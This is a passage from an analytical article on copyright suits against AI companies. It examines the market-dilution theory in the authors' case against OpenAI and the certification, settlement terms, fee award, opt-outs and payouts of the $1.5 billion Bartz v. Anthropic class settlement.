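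The tweets are embarrassing for OpenAI, especially as Martin is a plaintiff. But Gogineni joined the company in 2022 and wrote them in 2025, so they are weak evidence of why OpenAI trained GPT-3 on books years earlier. OpenAI says that it wanted to build a general-purpose tool and that its models almost never reproduce the books. Its expert found text from the books in about 14 of 20 million sampled chats, or 0.00007%. The authors' expert needed 5.3 million prompts to get three excerpts of more than 300 words. The longest was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel.

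The authors also argue that anyone who copies a work must justify taking that particular work. They say OpenAI could have built a model that recommends parks or writes code without Martin's novels, so it had no good reason to copy them. OpenAI replies that it needed an enormous amount of text and that any one book was as reasonable a choice as another. Much therefore depends on whether a company must justify copying each book or only the whole collection.

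### Market dilution

The authors' main argument about harm is market dilution, the theory that AI output hurts authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of them. Its best-known source is Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*, though the US Copyright Office had also put it forward. Chhabria's example was a reader who buys a romance novel by a language model instead of one by a person. "Indirect substitution is still substitution," he wrote. On the record, Geman comes closest to this theory in the 2023 complaint, which had already claimed a similar harm, that language models let anyone generate texts they would otherwise pay writers to create.

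Chhabria's remarks do not bind Stein or anyone else, because he ruled for Meta and did not need them for his decision. In a post about the US government's filing, Sag notes that Chhabria discussed dilution "without the benefit of briefing", and reports that the government rejects the theory. Alsup had also rejected it, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The authors reply that a machine, unlike a child, can produce endless books at almost no cost.

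OpenAI answers that copyright protects writers from copying, not from competition. The Supreme Court has said that even if a savage parody destroys demand for the original, that harm does not count under copyright law. OpenAI argues that if a kind of harm doesn't count, its scale doesn't matter. Chhabria thought that scale did matter, and that judges should not ignore an obvious threat to the incentive to write just because it was new.

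Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, gives the position of Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use in the interest of authors who build on existing works. It calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted the dilution theory for AI might later have to consider it against human writers who learned from a bestseller. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued that *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn cannot keep rival romances off the market if they copy nothing from her.

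Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that as the models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes an OpenAI post of excerpts from filings that favour fair use. The post quoted Sag, who had backed neither side, and left out the Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation agreed that training was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

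Even if dilution counts as harm, the authors need the kind of evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. They cite studies that found a surge of new books after ChatGPT's release and AI-generated titles near the top of Amazon's Kindle rankings. One study found that books without AI text sold worse as a group when this happened. OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, instead examined sales of the plaintiffs' own books. He found no systematic decline after OpenAI launched its products, and no significant difference between more than 100 of those books and a control group of books OpenAI had not trained on.

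The control group is of little use for measuring dilution, because a flood of AI thrillers would hurt every thriller, whether or not OpenAI had trained on it, and both groups could lose sales. The lack of any general decline is a bigger problem for the authors. But the plaintiffs include John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and Martin, whose readers look for them by name, and Chhabria himself doubted that AI books would take many sales from writers like them. Geman's 2023 warning was about "writers as a whole". If she is right, the damage should appear first among lesser-known writers of genre fiction, and Leonard's study was not designed to detect it there.

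The authors also have to connect the harm to the copying. They say OpenAI did not need their books to build a useful model. But if a model trained only on licensed and public domain text could also write passable romances, AI-written books would flood the market anyway, and copying the authors' books would not be the cause. The authors answer that good books made the models good enough to compete, which is close to Geman's claim about a "vastly different" product. Nobody has published a test of this that compares the sales of novels written by models trained with and without such books.

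As of early December 2026, Stein had not ruled or certified a class. The case will go to trial if he finds that the two sides disagree about facts that matter, according to the Authors Guild (2026).

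## Class actions as a way to hold AI companies to account

In March 2025 the authors in *Bartz* asked Judge Alsup to let them sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had pirated. Daily Journal attributes the motion's argument to Geman, though the whole legal team supported it. The team argued that few owners could afford to sue a rich AI company alone, and that one owner's damages were "insufficient to compensate the average rights holder" for the time and cost.

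The firms' fees show how expensive it would be to sue over one book. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists their lawyers' rates as $550 to $2,250 an hour. At the lowest rate, the usual $750 minimum in statutory damages for one book buys about 80 minutes of work, and the $150,000 maximum buys about 270 hours. The two firms had spent about 22,500 hours on *Bartz* by December 2025. A suit over one novel would have taken far less time, since much of the work involved tasks such as listing the class's books, but Anthropic could have fought just as hard over fair use.

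Douglas Winthrop, one of Anthropic's lead lawyers, answered that statutory damages exist "to give litigation value to each individual case". He also objected that a class action would stop Anthropic from looking for flaws in individual claims. For example, a publisher might claim for a novel whose rights had already gone back to the author. He added that a class could bind people around the world who had never heard of the case.

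Winthrop's first point is fair for some owners. An author with twenty registered books could seek up to $3 million, enough to interest a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins. The owners who later left the class fit this pattern to some extent, since the 350 valid opt-outs covered 1,802 books, or about five each. The plaintiffs' argument is much stronger for an author with one book.

### Whom Alsup included

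Alsup sided with the authors on 17 July 2025. He said it was a classic case for a class action, because Anthropic had taken all the books from pirate libraries and it would be "straightforward to prove the class-wide wrong done".

He addressed the concern about individual flaws by keeping the class narrow. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, so the lawyers could match a downloaded file to a copyright registration. The owner had to have registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Timely registration made statutory damages available and allowed the court to presume that the certificate was valid without examining each book's history.

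Because the class was defined so neatly, many authors whose books Anthropic had pirated got nothing. Some had self-published and never registered their books. Others were foreign authors, or had publishers who neglected the paperwork.

Alsup also refused to certify a subclass for Books3, the dataset that had prompted the suit, most likely because its files were harder to match to registrations. The authors' lawyers learned about the other two libraries only after suing. Geman and Nelson (2025), in *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson*, say that Anthropic had not disclosed those downloads publicly. The evidence eventually ran to more than two million pages and 20 depositions. This is some of the best support for Geman's view of these suits, because without the litigation the public might never have known about most of the piracy. But the case settled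 before six more planned depositions, including that of Anthropic's chief executive.

### The price of 482,460 books

The final list had 482,460 books. The possible awards for them varied enormously:

| Award per book | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million | Minimum for innocent infringement |
| $750 | $362 million | Ordinary minimum |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | The settlement, before deductions |
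| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | Maximum without wilful infringement |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | Maximum for wilful infringement |

Geman's colleagues have given most of the public explanation for accepting about 2% of the maximum. Justin Nelson told Todd that the authors could have received anything from nothing to $150,000 a book, and the top figure only "if Anthropic could pay". On Law disrupted, Rohit Nath pointed to Meta's victory in a similar case and Google's earlier win over Google Books. An appeals court might also have overturned the class certification, which Anthropic was already challenging.

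Both lawyers cited research showing that $750 is the most common award. In their final approval motion, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser identify the study as a 2023 paper by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman. The study is a weak guide to this case because few copyright defendants have downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. Nath said the team had built "a great record for willful infringement", which would have justified a higher award.

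Still, the case for the settlement doesn't depend on the study. If the authors had an even chance of winning, they would have needed an average award of more than $6,200 a book to do better at trial, and they would have waited years for the appeals. A jury might well have awarded that much, but nobody could have known that in advance.

According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), the company's IPO in November 2026 was worth $81.3 billion. That is more than the maximum award, which seems to weaken Nelson's doubt about Anthropic's ability to pay. The lawyers could not have counted on the IPO in August 2025, and a court might have cut an award of that size anyway. But the IPO does support the objectors who said that $1.5 billion was too little to deter a company like Anthropic.

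### Dividing the money

Geman spoke more about how to divide the money than about the total. She told Todd that the plan's "north stars" were copying the industry's contracts and being fair and transparent. Every book receives an equal sum, largely because, she said, the books "were treated the same by Anthropic".

At first, class counsel wanted a working group of authors' and publishers' representatives to help decide how co-owners would share the money. Geman recalled on the podcast that Alsup told the lawyers to do it themselves. She welcomed his 34 "on-the-nose" questions. The team's answers ran to 53 pages and had to show that it had thought everything through.

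Equal payment fits Geman's theory of piracy, because if the wrong is the download, Anthropic did the same thing to a bestseller as to a monograph that sold 300 copies. Equal payment fits less well with her statements about harm to writers' livelihoods, since that harm must vary a great deal from book to book. One class member, Dale Carson, objected that books with a more important function should be paid more than fiction and humour. Class counsel replied that Anthropic had taken millions of files without regard to any book's value. That reply seems right for this case, and measuring the value of each book would have taken far too long.

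Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse* shows what happens to one book's share:

1. The book's equal part of the $1.5 billion is $3,109.
2. Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the named plaintiffs take about $254, leaving $2,855.
3. Owners had claimed only 440,490 of the books by April 2026, and the money for the rest goes to those who claimed. This raises the payment to $3,127, a figure that the novelist Courtney Milan worked out in posts reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).
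4. If the default equal split applies, Graeber and his publisher get about $1,564 each, plus any interest.

The equal split is the default for everything except educational books, whose contracts vary too much. Owners can claim a different share, and Theodore Cheng, a neutral official appointed by the court, settles disputes they can't resolve themselves. Nelson said the default reflects most contracts with trade and academic publishers.

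Many authors were still angry about the settlement. Bloomsbury has 14,087 books on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Writer Beware quoted one author whose publisher failed to register three of her books, so she got nothing for them. The publisher took half the money for the two it did register.

Lea Bishop, a copyright law professor, argued that no evidence or law supported the equal split and that publishers had negotiated it without authors taking part. Class counsel replied that all three named plaintiffs were authors and that the working group had represented both sides. Geman's principle of honouring contracts is a reason for the split, but following it also preserves any unfairness in those contracts.

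### What class members gave up

In exchange for the money, class members gave up their past claims over listed books. Geman and Nelson's declaration says these claims cover Anthropic's downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the books. Class members therefore cannot sue over training on those books before 25 August 2025, even though the payment was for piracy.

The settlement does not bar other claims, because it gives Anthropic no licence to download, scan or train on anything. A novelist could still sue if Claude reproduced chapters of her book, whenever that happened, or if Anthropic trained a new model on it in 2027. She would have to overcome a fair use defence.

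### Objections and fees

Judge Martínez-Olguín considered 54 objections and comments, and in July 2026 she rejected every objection. She found that those who wanted more money had pointed to the top of the damages range without realistically assessing the risks of a trial. Some people wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or set up a licensing scheme, but she ruled that these demands went beyond the case.

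Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. They had no standing to object, though they kept their right to sue. This is an awkward result for a suit meant to hold a company to account, because the judge did not have to answer the people with the strongest complaint about the class.

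The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, or 20% of the fund, then lowered the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall. She instead valued their past and expected work at their hourly rates, which came to $27.1 million, and multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the risk they took and the result they achieved. The resulting fee was $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund. The reduction was worth about $195 for each claimed book.

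She also cut the awards to the named plaintiffs from the requested $50,000 to $15,000 each. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Graeber said he was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together against Anthropic, but he had turned down a lot of work during the case. "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically," he said.

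### Those who left and those who did not know

John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, opted out of the class to seek more money. In December 2025 he and five other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity. They chose to sue as individuals, arguing that class settlements let AI companies settle valuable claims for too little. Writer Beware also reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed a group of joined suits. These cases will test Winthrop's claim that owners don't need a class, at least for those with prominent books or several books.

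One of the 100 is the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whose experience supports Winthrop's warning about people who don't know they are in a class. She learned of the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, a day after the opt-out deadline. She speaks Spanish and could not understand the notice, and she then had a stroke. Martínez-Olguín let Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, opt out late, but refused to let Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had sent several notices, do the same.

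The administrator sent notices that did not bounce to 506,194 potential class members, covering 99.5% of the books. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3% of the books, whereas by some estimates fewer than 10% of class members usually take part in a settlement. This is strong evidence that the claims process worked, but weaker evidence that class members approved of the settlement, because a large publisher could claim thousands of books at once, and anyone who missed the opt-out deadline could only claim or get nothing. For roughly 40,000 books, nobody had claimed or opted out by that month. The owners of those books have lost their legal claims over past conduct and may never be paid.

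### Payments

The first payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They were set at about 70% of each award, or $2,204 a book, because Anthropic had not yet paid the last $450 million. Entangled Text reports that Anthropic's flotation made that sum due within 30 days instead of in September 2027. Payments for books whose owners disagree about their shares must wait for a later round.

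In August, two groups of lawyers who had worked on the case without being class counsel appealed their exclusion from the fees, and at the end of the month a class member appealed the settlement itself. The administrator scheduled the payments despite the appeals.

### The pressure to settle

Anthropic told the appeals court that class certification put it in a "death knell" situation, in which it would likely be forced to settle whatever the merits. It signed the settlement term sheet 39 days after Alsup certified the class, before the appeals court had decided whether to hear the challenge.

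Legal scholars have argued over this kind of pressure for decades. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, made influential arguments on both sides. In 1995 he threw out a class action by people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of 13 individual trials, and Posner objected to making them stake their survival on one jury. But in 2004 he defended a class action by borrowers with small claims, because without it none of them would sue, since "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

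Posner's second argument applies fairly well to most authors' claims, which are larger than $30 but too small to justify years of litigation. His first also applies, because statutory damages do not have to match the harm. Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland argued in a 2009 article that such awards are often arbitrary and sometimes grossly excessive. A class action multiplies that uncertainty by the number of books. In *Bartz*, the lowest and highest awards Anthropic faced were about $72 billion apart.

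Unlike the manufacturers in the blood products case, who had won nearly every trial, Anthropic had already failed to persuade Alsup that its pirated library was fair use. The settlement therefore reflected a weak defence as well as the size of the class.

### "This is just the start"

The settlement set no legal precedent, although Nelson told Todd that it "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners". TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) points out that no appeals court will now review Alsup's ruling. The authors lost on training before Alsup and then gave up the chance to appeal. Nelson also called the settlement "a proof of concept", which is more accurate. It shows that a court can certify a class of copyright owners against an AI company, and that the company may then pay a large sum.

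The settlement makes downloading from shadow libraries look expensive to other companies, but Alsup's order also showed them a cheaper way to get books, which is to buy print copies and scan them. Authors in another suit say Meta started scanning print books because of that order. If they are right, the case has pushed a company towards buying copies without bringing authors any closer to the consent that Geman wants.

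Geman said "This is just the start" in the Lieff Cabraser statement on final approval. She had made a similar point to Todd in October 2025, when she listed the other cases. Her firm and Susman Godfrey were suing OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Databricks, and her firm was working with other lawyers to pursue Meta over torrenting.

Unlike *Bartz*, the OpenAI and Microsoft case could produce a ruling against an AI company on training that an appeals court upholds. If an appeals court instead upheld a decision for OpenAI, that ruling would bind the federal trial courts in New York and weaken authors' bargaining position in all the other cases.
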